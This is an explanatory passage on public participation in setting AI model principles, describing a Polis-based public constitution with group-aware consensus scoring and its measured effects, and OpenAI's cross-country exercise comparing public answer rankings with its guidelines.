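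The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. They couldn't balance the sample by race because the survey company didn't track it. They also excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, which probably removed some of the people least likely to have a say otherwise.

Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements. They proposed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, which left 275.

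To stop a large group from outvoting a small one, the researchers sorted participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. They scored each statement $s$ by multiplying the shares of the groups that agreed with it:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

The lowest group-aware consensus (GAC) score that got a statement into the constitution was about 0.72. The larger group had nearly two thirds of the participants. If 95% of that group and 40% of the smaller one agree with a statement, about three quarters of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38 and fails. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74 and passes.

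This protects the smaller group from principles it opposes, but the larger group can likewise block principles the smaller group wants. The groups are also based on votes, not demographics, so if poorer participants were spread across both groups, richer participants could outvote them in each. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is broadly right, though a bare majority was not enough.

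About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitution, so any consistent difference in behaviour should come from the constitution.

The two models performed about equally well on tests of knowledge, mathematics and helpfulness. The model with the public's constitution relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a bias test whose questions don't contain enough information to answer.

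But it did not reduce the inequality in agreement. On OpinionQA, its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very liberal to very conservative, and the gaps between the groups did not measurably change. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often, in line with the public's wish for impartiality. So a model can follow principles the public chose and still match the public's opinions less well. Huang and colleagues report OpinionQA results only for political groups, so the effect on agreement by income, education or age is unknown.

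OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a later exercise that covered more countries but gave the public a smaller role. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. Participants ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts, rather than writing or voting on principles. A version of GPT-5 ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's guidelines, the Model Spec.

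People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. If agreement means putting two answers in the same order, random rankings would agree half the time. Most of the disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes to the guidelines, then adopted some and rejected or postponed others after an internal review. In that review, OpenAI also considered risks that participants had not been asked to weigh, such as large-scale political manipulation. It did not check the final proposals with the participants.

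The exercise focused on preferences that participants shared and was not designed to detect minority opinions. OpenAI suggests that future work could define several defaults for different value systems. OpenAI breaks down the 80% agreement by section of the guidelines, not by age, education or ethnicity. But it has published the participants' responses, and if these can be linked to demographic details, other researchers could check whether the guidelines suit some groups better than others.
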